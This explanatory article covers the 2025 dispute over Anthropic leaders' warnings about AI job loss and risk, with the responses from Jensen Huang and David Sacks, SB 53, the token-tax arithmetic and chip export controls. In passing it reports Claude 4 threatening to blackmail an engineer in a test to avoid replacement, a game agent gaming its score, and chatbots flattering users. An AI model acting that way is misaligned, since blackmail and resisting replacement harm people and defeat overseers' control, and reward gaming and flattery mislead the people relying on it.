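# The 2025 backlash against Anthropic's public warnings about AI risk and job loss

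## What Anthropic said in 2025 and who objected

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company that sells the Claude models and calls safety its mission. In 2025 two of its leaders publicly warned about the technology it builds. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in May that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Jack Clark, a co-founder, wrote in October that he was "deeply afraid" of systems that their makers do not fully understand. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the job forecast in June. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October of spreading fear to shape regulation to its advantage.

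Amodei and Clark were saying in public what they believed about the harms of their own company's technology. Listeners may suspect that such warnings are hype, since a product that frightens its maker sounds powerful, or that the call for rules has a commercial motive. In the May interview, published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei acknowledged that it was "a very strange set of dynamics" for a company to tell people to worry about where its own technology is going.

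### The company and the four men

Amodei and six colleagues, including his sister Daniela, left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, cited reports that many of the founders left over OpenAI's direction and safety culture. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to pursue a stated public purpose as well as shareholder returns. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

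In November 2025, CBS News reported that Anthropic was valued at $183 billion and had around 300,000 business customers, which brought in about 80% of its revenue. The 2025 warnings therefore came from a company that sold AI to businesses, many of them the kind of employers whose hiring the job forecast concerned.

Amodei was a researcher before he took the role. Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, introduced him at a public talk as a former senior research scientist at Google Brain who became OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT. Clark, who is British, was a technology journalist before he joined OpenAI soon after its founding. He was Anthropic's head of policy during the 2025 dispute. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) dates his appointment as head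 of public benefit to 11 March 2026. He now leads the Anthropic Institute, which studies the dangers of AI and its effects on work, and Sarah Heck leads the public policy team.

In 2025, Huang was chief executive of Nvidia, the leading supplier of chips for training and running AI models, and held no government post.

Sacks is a Silicon Valley investor who co-founded the firm Craft Ventures in 2017. He raised money for Donald Trump's 2024 campaign, partly through an event at his San Francisco home. In December 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported, Trump named him AI and crypto "czar", an informal title for an official who coordinates policy on one subject across the government. Sacks served as a special government employee, a status that US rules limit to 130 days of work in any 12 months.

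Bose reported for Reuters on 26 March 2026 that Sacks was stepping down as AI and crypto czar because his time in the role had run out. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a federal advisory committee. The White House named Huang to the same council, according to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. Sacks has continued to comment publicly. In September, he argued that product liability should discipline AI companies and that the government should not set up a system of approvals, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

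### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build such models, and lawmakers use the word "frontier" to separate them from the many thousands of firms that build products on top of the models. SB 53, the California law at the center of this dispute, deals with the safety of a "foundation model" from a "frontier developer", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks.

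Preemption occurs when a federal law or order blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules. Congress can preempt state law by replacing it with a national standard, or it can forbid states to act without setting one. Anthropic said it wanted a national standard and objected to a ban without one. The White House also supported some sort of federal policy, as Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted, so the disagreement was over what states could do while Congress had not passed one.

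Regulatory capture occurs when a firm or industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, usually by burdening rivals more than itself. In the textbook case, an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Sacks meant an earlier stage, in which a company helps bring about the rules. For example, a reporting duty that costs every developer the same amount is a far greater burden on a startup than on a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The accusation is hard to settle because a company can sincerely want a rule that also hurts its competitors.

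Export controls are government limits on selling or providing access to sensitive technology abroad. In AI, they mainly cover advanced chips and usually concern China. Anthropic wanted to keep these chips out of Chinese data centers. Nvidia sells them, and according to Bose, Sacks oversaw a loosening of the Biden administration's restrictions on shipments to China. Anthropic therefore disagreed with the administration over chips and had interests that conflicted with Nvidia's, regardless of what Huang or Sacks thought of its warnings.

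### The events of 2025

- 28 May: Axios published the interview in which Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. This statement is the job forecast that critics and supporters have argued about since.

- 11 June: Huang took a question about the forecast at a press briefing during Viva Technology, a trade show in Paris. He answered that he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that Amodei stood by his positions and had never claimed that only Anthropic could build AI safely.

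- 1 July: The US Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, from Trump's budget bill. Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) named Sacks among the White House advisers who had backed the ban, and Microsoft and Meta among the companies that had made it their top priority. More than 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures at the time, by the count of Tene, in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*. The Senate version worked through money. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment to strike it, objected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that states would have had to choose between enforcing their AI protections and taking federal broadband funds. Anthropic had also opposed the moratorium,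 calling it "too blunt".

- 29 September: Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed after the moratorium failed. The main duties appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, and companies and the public get a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows the attorney general to enforce civil penalties. It took effect at the start of 2026.

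- 13 October: Clark posted an essay in his newsletter, Import AI, that he had first delivered as a talk at a conference in Berkeley. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, compared advanced AI to a creature that people would prefer to mistake for a pile of clothes on a chair.

- 14 October: Sacks replied on the social network X. "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," he wrote, in a post that Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported the same day. He added a sentence, which Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, also quoted, blaming Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

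- 21 October: Amodei published a reply to what he called inaccurate claims about the company's policy positions. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, listed areas of agreement with the Trump administration and defended the support for SB 53. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) found no change in the company's positions, but saw pressure on it to do damage control.

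- November: Amodei repeated the job forecast on the CBS television program *60 Minutes*. When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," an exchange that Fortune (2025) reported. He said he was uncomfortable with a few companies making such decisions and gave this as a reason for regulation.

The timing partly explains why October's objection was so much more political than June's. Huang was answering a reporter's question at a trade show, before Congress had decided on the moratorium. Sacks wrote 15 weeks after his side lost the Senate vote, and about two weeks after California enacted the kind of law the moratorium would have blocked or at least discouraged.

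### Two kinds of warning

Amodei and Clark warned about different things. On *60 Minutes*, Amodei named three subjects the company thinks about: the economic impacts of AI, its misuse, and loss of control over a model. The job forecast falls under economic impacts. Misuse includes a terrorist group using a model to design a biological weapon, and loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. Either could end in catastrophe even if AI replaced no office workers, and AI could eliminate entry-level jobs while doing exactly what its users ask.

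The two kinds of warning also call for different evidence. Amodei's job forecast has numbers and a deadline, so employment statistics can count for or against it, and a strong job market in 2030 would refute it. Clark's essay has no numbers or deadline. He based his fear on what developers see in their own tests, such as signs that a model can tell something about its situation, and on the early use of AI to help build its successors, so a strong job market would barely affect his argument.

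The warnings about catastrophe and job loss also lead to different policies. In the May interview, Amodei talked about retraining and a tax on AI companies' revenue. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic supported, responds to the danger of catastrophe. Its duties concern safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers, and it includes neither retraining nor a tax. The case for the law therefore does not depend on the job forecast.

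Huang and Sacks were responding to different warnings. Huang was asked about jobs in Paris, and he answered partly with an economic argument that some jobs would disappear, many others would appear, and companies that become more productive hire more people. Sacks's post, a response to Clark, attacked the effect of state laws on startups and Anthropic's motive for making claims about AI behavior and employment, but it did not dispute the claims themselves.

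The two sets of objections overlap somewhat. Huang also said that Amodei thinks AI is "so scary that only they should do it", a remark about motive that comes close to what Sacks alleged four months later. Clark mentioned unemployment in passing and suggested that a worried public should force AI companies to share economic data. CBS News reported a broader complaint from Silicon Valley that Amodei overstates the risks to help Anthropic's reputation and business, which could apply to either kind of warning. Still, Huang's economic argument and Sacks's allegation about motives need separate answers, because good motives would not make the job forecast more accurate.

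### The questions in dispute

- Is the job forecast sound? Employment data can begin to answer this, although the longest period Amodei allowed runs to May 2030 and he said only that the losses "could" happen.

- Who gains from the rules that Anthropic supported? That depends on which companies SB 53 covers and what it costs them to comply. The sincerity of Amodei and Clark does not settle it, since a rule can favor a company whose leaders believe every word they say.

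- What did the warnings cost Anthropic in Washington? The difficulty is in isolating their effect. Anthropic had also fought the moratorium, and Axios pointed out that Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris for president and had been absent from White House technology events.

- How did the public and Anthropic's customers respond? Huang and Sacks could speak for a chipmaker and an administration. Voters worried about their jobs, and businesses deciding whether to buy Claude, had their own reasons to welcome the warnings or to resent them.

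## Why Amodei and Clark chose to warn in public

Amodei and Clark gave much the same reason for speaking out, which is that the people who build AI see what it can do before anyone else and owe the public an honest account of it. Clark has said, however, that he does not share Amodei's forecast of job losses.

### The job forecast

Amodei told Axios that AI "could" eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He gave no probability for this forecast. "Half" refers only to entry-level jobs, a much smaller group than all white-collar jobs.

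Amodei's forecast is unusual because it combines mass unemployment with a boom. He described a possible future in which the economy grows by 10% a year, the government balances its budget and 20% of people have no job. Companies would cut staff because software does the work more cheaply, rather than because sales have fallen, as in an ordinary recession. Strong growth would therefore not prove the forecast wrong.

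Amodei's wording has varied. In the same month, he told CNN that AI could automate away "up to" half of these jobs within five years (Nolan, 2025, *Anthropic researchers predict a 'pretty terrible decade' for humans*). In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI could "displace" half of them, and in a footnote that it "will disrupt" half. A disrupted job may survive in another form, so the verb affects what would count as a correct forecast. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that his emphasis had changed again by May 2026. In July, Anthropic's head of economics argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, according to Fortune (2026).

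Some of Amodei's staff were more confident than he was. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, said on a podcast in 2025 that a drop in the number of white-collar workers was very likely within two years and close to certain within five. According to Nolan, Douglas reasoned that existing methods could automate such work, given enough of the right data, even if AI progress stalled.

### How the losses would happen

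Axios described a sequence of events that Amodei and others feared, beginning with AI companies improving their models until they match or beat people at more and more tasks. In May 2025, Anthropic's data showed that people were mainly using AI to help them do a job rather than to do the job for them. Amodei expected use to shift toward full automation in perhaps "a couple of years or less".

Employers would first stop opening new positions and stop refilling the ones that people leave. Then they would replace existing staff with agents, which are AI systems that carry out work on their own. Axios expected this last step to come suddenly, once agents work as well as people. An agent that is slightly worse than a person saves little, because someone still has to check and finish its work. Once an agent is good enough to work without that help, a company can run as many copies of it as it likes.

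Entry-level workers are the most exposed, because they do much of the routine work that models handle well and a company can shrink that group without dismissing anyone. Axios cited Aneesh Raman, a LinkedIn executive, who gave the examples of junior software developers and of the paralegals and first-year lawyers who used to learn by reviewing documents. These losses are hard to see at first, because a job that a company never advertises does not show up as a layoff, so if Amodei is right about the sequence, people who wait for visible proof will get it late.

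The interview barely covered why displaced workers would not find other jobs, as they have after earlier waves of automation. Amodei addressed that question in January 2026, using farming as his example. When machines do 90% of a job, a worker can spend all their time on the remaining 10% and produce ten times as much. Employment doesn't fall if customers want ten times the output. Farm work did collapse once machines did nearly everything, but people moved into factories and later into offices.

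Amodei would bet "pretty strongly" against a repeat, for four reasons:

- AI is improving faster than earlier technologies did, which gives workers and employers less time to adjust.

- It covers a wide range of mental work. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general abilities, so a graduate who finds no opening in one field can usually try another. AI may close all three at once, and it may also be good at whatever new jobs appear.

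- It tends to advance from the bottom of the ability ladder to the top. The people it displaces may therefore share a lower level of general ability, which retraining does little to change.

- Developers find the gaps in a model's skills and train the next model to fill them, so the leftover tasks that used to keep people employed may not last.

Amodei concedes that speed alone would only make the transition more painful. His case for lasting job loss depends mostly on the idea that AI replaces human labor in general rather than particular occupations.

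Amodei also answers several objections. He says the forecast already allows for businesses adopting technology slowly. He thinks AI able to do most jobs may be only one or two years away, and the longer range of one to five years leaves time for adoption. He expects robots to limit how many people can turn to physical work instead, and is less sure about jobs where customers want a human being. Economists might also appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialize. Amodei answers that if AI is thousands of times more productive, even tiny costs of dealing with people could make trade with them not worthwhile, and human wages could be very low.

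### The duty to warn

Amodei told Axios that AI companies "have a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". These companies test their models before release and can see how customers use them, so they learn early which tasks AI can take over. He said most of the affected workers were "unaware that this is about to happen". Other leading AI executives had described the same fear to Axios, but only in private.

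On this view, silence does harm, because a student who hears the warning in time can choose a different career, and a government can prepare its unemployment system. "The first step is warn," Amodei said. He gave the same reason a year later in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that he wanted policymakers and businesses to have the best chance to adapt and was not trying to be a "prophet of doom".

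The argument is stronger on what AI can do than on what employers will do. Anthropic knows before any outsider whether a new Claude model writes working code. But whether a bank then hires fewer graduates also depends on its customers, its competitors and the law, which AI developers have less of an advantage in understanding. Unnamed executives privately agreed with Amodei, but they work in the same industry and could be making the same mistake.

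In a March 2026 interview, *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (Thompson, 2026), Clark said that technology companies had lost "huge amounts of trust" by making overly rosy predictions, and that it would be "negligent" not to say how AI could go wrong. He was replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had pointed out that Ford and General Motors did not talk in the 1910s and 1920s about how many people cars would kill. Clark also said he did not agree with Amodei's job forecast. He thought that big changes in employment take a long time to work through an economy, and that if AI makes a country much richer, its people can choose to pay for more teachers and nurses.

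Amodei knew that people might doubt a warning from someone selling the product. He had spent the day of the Axios interview on stage, promoting Claude's ability to write code. Anthropic had released Claude 4 a week earlier and disclosed that the model tried to blackmail an engineer in a test. The model had access to emails suggesting that the engineer was about to replace it with another system and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair.

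Amodei said that critics who call the warnings hype should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" Preparing for job losses that never come would waste some money and cause needless worry, while ignoring losses that do come could leave millions of people without help. This is a reasonable argument for cheap precautions such as collecting better data, but anyone who predicts a disaster could make the same argument, and it does not make the forecast any more likely.

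### The remedies and the token tax

Most of the remedies in the May interview were modest. Amodei had created the Anthropic Economic Index, which publishes data on how people in different occupations use Claude, and he hoped other AI companies would release similar figures. He had also set up a council of economic advisers. Axios added ideas from its conversations with Anthropic and others, including briefing all members of Congress, retraining workers and helping people use AI in their current jobs.

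The boldest proposal was a "token tax", named after tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and produces. Amodei suggested that each time a company makes money from someone's use of a model, perhaps 3% of that revenue should go to the government, which would redistribute it. He said the tax was "not in my economic interest". Axios wrote that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI became as powerful as he expected.

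At 3%, each $1 trillion of tax requires about $33.3 trillion of AI revenue. US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, is roughly $30 trillion, judging by Amodei's remark in January 2026 that $600 billion is about 2% of it. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about a thousandth of the required revenue, according to the research firm Sacra, which cites the company's filing to sell shares to the public. Sacra estimates that revenue was running at $80 billion a year by the end of October.

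| AI revenue | Amount | Yield of a 3% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Anthropic, one year at the October 2026 rate | $80 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Amodei's scenario for the whole industry, one year | $3 trillion | $90 billion |
| Revenue needed to raise $1 trillion | $33.3 trillion | $1 trillion |

The $3 trillion scenario comes from Amodei's January essay. He values all labor at $60 trillion a year and imagines AI doing a quarter of that work at a fifth of the price. Even then, a 3% tax would raise $90 billion a year and take about 11 years to reach $1 trillion. The $90 billion is also a high estimate, because his scenario counts chipmakers' revenue as well as that of companies selling AI. Raising "trillions" would therefore require a much higher rate, decades of collection or an AI industry about as large as today's US economy.

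Even small sums could help workers displaced by automation. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, published on 14 October 2025, described two outside researchers' proposal for a program to support these workers that could start at about $700 million a year. A 3% tax on Anthropic alone would have covered that in the first nine months of 2026. In the same post, the company said that taxes of this kind deserved serious study even though they would reduce its own revenue and profit. But customers might bear part of the cost. The think tank Brookings classes a token tax on final users as a tax on consumption, and sellers often pass such taxes on in their prices.

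Anthropic has since become more cautious about taxing AI use. In June 2026 it published a framework that matches policies to the level of unemployment. At about 5%, Anthropic (2026) recommends measures such as training grants and insurance for workers who have to take a lower-paid job. At about 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, it would support expanding unemployment benefits and rules that slow displacement. It lists a levy on AI use only as a candidate for the worst case, unemployment above historical peaks, and says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for that case. The company also committed $350 million to policy research and a fellowship for people early in their careers, according to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. That is about a third of what a 3% tax would have taken from its revenue between January and September.

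### Clark's "real and mysterious creature"

In his essay, Clark recalls seeing shapes in his dark bedroom as a child that proved to be harmless things, such as clothes on a chair, when he switched on the light. He argues that AI is different because the creatures are still there when the light is on. He calls today's systems "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and says some people are spending large sums to persuade the public otherwise.

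On its own, the phrase could mean that AI is alive, and Clark does write that he is sure it is "coming to life". But in a note he added after the talk, he said his argument didn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. He is frightened because something very complex is happening inside them that nobody can fully explain or predict.

One of Clark's reasons is that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. They set up the conditions for training and then run tests to find out what they have made. Another is that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, showed a jump in signs of "situational awareness", meaning that the model sometimes acted as though it knew what it was. Clark compares this to a hammer that comes off the factory line and says it is a hammer.

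Another reason is that an AI system can pursue the wrong goal. In 2016, when Clark and Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they published a recording of a program that had learned to play a boat-racing video game by trying to score points. The boat kept circling instead of finishing the race, crashing into walls and catching fire, because it could keep hitting the same high-scoring target. Clark thinks chatbots have the same problem, since training rewards them for something that only roughly matches being helpful. He describes a friend who, during manic episodes, announces plans to sell everything and leave. Clark tells him to get some sleep, but a chatbot might tell him he is absolutely right.

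Clark also worries about AI helping to build its successors. A few years earlier it had been useless for that work, then it sped up programmers slightly, and by late 2025 it was writing meaningful parts of the tools developers use to train new models. He fears that a future system might have its own ideas about how its successor should be designed. People have observed the behavior of the boat and the flattering chatbot, but this fear is speculative. Clark writes that no system does this today, but that he cannot rule it out.

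In the essay, Clark describes himself as an optimist about both how far the technology will go and the chances of making it safe, though he adds that "success isn't certain". He devotes much of the essay to what the public should do, and wants AI developers to spend less time pressing their own theories of disaster and more time listening to labor groups, social groups and religious leaders. He says people who are anxious about jobs, children's safety or AI systems with the wrong goals should "force us" to publish data on each. He also expects a crisis at some point, and says one would give policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". That remark is the closest the essay comes to the political strategy that Sacks alleged the next day.

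### Warning without "doomerism"

Three months after that accusation, Amodei repeated his warnings at greater length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay he showed to Axios before publishing it. He wrote that it was meant to "jolt people awake". Besides job loss, misuse and loss of control, the essay covers governments that use AI to seize power and the unforeseen effects of very rapid progress. Some critics had mistakenly thought he was claiming that AI was already displacing workers, and he agreed with them that it probably was not.

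Near the start, Amodei rejects "doomerism", meaning both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about the risks. He says some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 made a backlash inevitable by demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them and using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. He wants people to admit uncertainty and, for now, to ask for limited rules while they look for evidence that would support stronger ones. He does not mention Clark, but Clark's description of AI as a mysterious creature coming to life is quite close to the language he advises against.

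Amodei wrote that the first step is for those closest to the technology "to simply tell the ...". Many people had advised him to stop advocating regulation and export controls because it might lead to unfavorable treatment. He answered that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year the company had been speaking up. That growth may reassure investors, but it also makes it harder to present the company's outspokenness as a sacrifice.

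Some people who are more worried about AI than Amodei thought he was still holding back. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi accused him of using "doomerism" as a slur and misrepresenting the arguments of people more alarmed than he is. Thezvi also complained that Amodei writes about "autonomy" when he should say that AI might take over and kill everyone, and warned that "at some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying." Amodei attributes much of the backlash to overheated rhetoric, while thezvi mainly blames a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests. If thezvi is right, milder language from Clark in October 2025 would have done little to protect Anthropic.

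## Huang's objection and other criticism of the job forecast

Most of Amodei's critics in 2025 thought he had gone too far. Jensen Huang was the best known of them. Executives at OpenAI also rejected the job forecast, and other critics dismissed it as advertising for Claude. Thezvi, by contrast, thought Amodei was holding back.

### What Huang said in Paris

Huang responded at Viva Technology on 11 June 2025 with an economic argument, an accusation about Amodei's motives and a view of how to make AI safe.

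Huang's economic argument, according to Nolan, was that "whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people." He agreed that AI would destroy some jobs but disagreed with Amodei about the net effect. He gave no numbers or deadline, which makes his prediction harder to check than Amodei's.

Huang questioned Amodei's motives, saying Amodei believed AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it, and so expensive that nobody else should. He added that Amodei thought AI was so powerful that everyone would lose their jobs, "which explains why they should be the only company building it". Amodei had forecast unemployment of 10–20%, which would be terrible but far from everyone losing their jobs.

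Huang thought that developers should work openly to make AI safe. He objected to companies that build AI "in a dark room" and then assure him that it is safe. Openness can mean publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run and study the model. It can also mean keeping the weights private and publishing safety procedures and test results, as Anthropic does. Published weights let outside researchers find flaws that the developer missed, but they also let anyone remove the safeguards. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot take them back. Neither kind of openness has much to do with employment, since a model can replace a junior lawyer whether or not its weights are public.

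### The argument over who should build AI

An Anthropic spokesperson denied that Amodei had ever said "only Anthropic" should build AI. The spokesperson also pointed out that Amodei had called for a national transparency standard covering all AI developers, including Anthropic.

Amodei himself responded to Huang's criticism on the Big Technology podcast on 30 July. The host, Alex Kantrowitz, summarized it as a claim that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and so wants to control the industry. "That's the most outrageous lie I've ever heard," Amodei replied, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). Kantrowitz apologized in case he had misquoted Huang, but Amodei said the words were correct and that the words themselves were outrageous.

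Amodei said Anthropic wanted a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others feel pressure to copy it. His main example was the responsible scaling policy, a commitment to add safeguards as models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first one, and he said people at other companies who wanted a similar policy could then tell their bosses that Anthropic already had one. He also said Anthropic publishes its research on how models work internally, even though that research sometimes has commercial value.

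This is good evidence against the claim that Amodei wants a monopoly, but weaker evidence against the milder suspicion that Anthropic's ideas about safety always give it a reason to grow. In the same answer, Amodei said that "it helps to be a powerful commercial competitor" when setting an example.

Nvidia's response went further than Huang had in Paris. A spokesperson accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" and said this would make AI "less safe and secure, and less democratic". Lichtenberg (2025) published the statement in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* on 1 August, more than ten weeks before Sacks used the phrase "regulatory capture". Nvidia complained about the effect on freely available models, while Sacks complained about state laws and startups.

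Amodei had called open source a "red herring", arguing that large language models are opaque. A programmer can read an ordinary program's source code and see what it does, but nobody can do that with billions of weights. He is right about the difference, but it does not refute Nvidia's point, because people who have the weights can still test a model, modify it and run it without the developer's permission.

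### When higher productivity creates jobs

Huang's claim that more productive companies hire more people is sometimes true. As in Amodei's farming example, it depends on whether customers want enough extra output to make up for the labor saved on each unit.

Suppose a firm employs 100 people who each review 10 contracts a week, and AI lets each of them review 20. The number of jobs then depends on how many contracts clients send.

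| Contracts per week with AI | Workers needed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (no growth in demand) | 50 | −50 |
| 1,500 | 75 | −25 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 150 | +50 |

Output per worker has doubled, so demand has to more than double before the firm adds jobs. Even if demand grows by 50%, the firm needs a quarter fewer workers.

Demand usually grows because the price falls, but the price may not fall by much. If a contract review used to cost $100, half of it wages, then doubling each worker's output brings the cost down to $75, before the firm pays for the AI. A 25% discount would have to double the number of contracts reviewed to keep employment level. That could happen if many small businesses currently sign contracts that no lawyer has read. It is much less likely for annual audits, since few companies would buy two a year however cheap they became.

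Huang's claim can also be true of a company but false of its industry. Imagine two firms that each have 100 workers and 1,000 contracts a week. One adopts AI, cuts its price and takes all of its rival's clients, while the market grows to 2,400 contracts a week. That firm now needs 120 workers, so it has hired 20 people while becoming more productive. Its rival has closed, and the industry has gone from 200 jobs to 120.

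The best argument on Huang's side is that clients who pay less for contracts can spend the savings on other things, which creates work elsewhere in the economy even if law firms hire no one. Economists call the belief that there is a fixed amount of work the "lump of labor" fallacy.

Amodei's forecast implies extremely fast productivity growth. If the economy grew by 10% a year for five years, as in the boom he described, while unemployment rose from about 4% to 20%, output would be 61% higher with about 17% fewer people working. Output per worker would nearly double, growing by about 14% a year, compared with a long-run US average of roughly 2%. Amodei does expect AI to be unlike any earlier technology, but such a productivity boom would have no modern US precedent.

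### "If the world runs out of ideas"

Huang gave CNN a more careful version of his argument in July 2025: "If the world runs out of ideas, then productivity gains translates to job loss" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Jensen Huang says AI isn't likely to cause mass layoffs*). His evidence was that productivity and employment had both risen over the past 300, 100 and 60 years.

Population growth alone would have raised employment over 300 years. A better argument for Huang is that unemployment has not climbed steadily over that time, despite enormous gains in productivity. People whose old work disappeared mostly found other work, although the history shows little about how long they waited or whether the new work paid as well.

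New ideas create jobs only if people are needed to carry them out. Huang assumes they will be, while Amodei thinks AI may be able to do much of the new work too. This is their main economic disagreement, and it can't be settled with evidence from past technologies because none was as general as AI. Huang also told CNN that robots using AI could fill a shortage of 30 to 40 million skilled workers. That might help economic growth, but it would leave fewer openings for office workers who need a new occupation.

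By May 2026 Huang was arguing that the warnings did harm. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026) describes an interview in which he called it "ridiculous" to scare people with talk of AI eliminating 50% of entry-level jobs. He did not name Amodei. He said such predictions came from "people who are like me, CEOs", who develop a "God complex" and think they know everything. He said it would be "hurtful" if they persuaded graduates not to become software engineers and the country turned out to need more of them.

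This is a serious objection to Amodei's argument for speaking out. Amodei wants students to hear the warning in time to choose a different career. The warning can do good only by changing people's decisions, and those decisions do damage if it is wrong. However, Huang had given young people similar advice. In *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning*, Thubron recalled that Huang had said more than once in 2024 that AI would make programming skills less important, and had suggested that people, especially children, concentrate on subjects such as biology, education, manufacturing or farming.

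Huang supported his 2026 argument by distinguishing a job's task from its purpose. A software engineer's task is to write code, while the purpose is to solve problems and notice what people need, and that purpose remains when AI writes the code. The distinction is most reassuring for experienced engineers, because employers often hire beginners for the tasks and expect them to learn the rest on the job.

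He also said that people who predict mass job losses assume the world needs a fixed amount of code, perhaps a billion lines a day, when it needs a trillion. By the arithmetic above, that thousandfold increase in demand protects engineers' jobs as long as AI multiplies each engineer's output by less than a thousand, but Huang did not estimate the multiplier.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, made a similar case using the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. More efficient steam engines, for example, led Britain to burn more coal. Slok expects lower prices for legal, consulting and financial services to increase demand so much that more people work in those fields. But steam engines still needed coal, so the comparison fails if software can supply the additional legal services without any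 of a lawyer's time.

### Nvidia's interest and the quarrel over chips

Nvidia and Anthropic were already fighting over chip exports before Amodei made his forecast. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the Trump administration to "close this loophole" by bringing Nvidia's H20 chip under export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). Anthropic also wanted foreign governments to sign agreements against smuggling before their countries could host certain data centers with more than 50,000 American chips.

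The public quarrel began on 30 April with Anthropic's post *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). It was about the "diffusion rule", a Biden-era regulation that sorted countries into three tiers and was due to take effect in May. Countries in the middle tier could buy up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a license. Anthropic asked the government to spend more on enforcement and to lower that limit, because smugglers could place several orders just below it. Anthropic wrote that documented smuggling cases involved hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, and that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed others with live lobsters.

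Almost four weeks before the job forecast, Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" and trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*). This was close to an accusation of regulatory capture. Anthropic replied that national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company".

The odd stories were based on real cases. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled* traced them to a woman caught in 2022 with 200 processors in a false belly, and to two men caught in 2023 with graphics chips among lobsters. The woman's processors were CPUs, the general-purpose chips found in any computer, so her case is weak evidence about smuggling of the large AI systems that the rule was meant to control.

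Huang later denied the broader claim, saying in Taipei on 17 May that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China*, 2025). According to Fortune, he argued that the latest systems were too big to smuggle because one weighed nearly two tons. By then Trump had decided to cancel the diffusion rule. At the Computex trade show that month, Huang called export controls "a failure" and said they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50% (Tom's Hardware, *Export control was a failure*, 2025).

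Anthropic and Nvidia remained on opposite sides of the debate over chip exports. In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that chips were the most important controllable factor in keeping the United States ahead of China. In his testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he urged the administration not to allow exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in export controls, since controls that slow Chinese developers slow some of its competitors.

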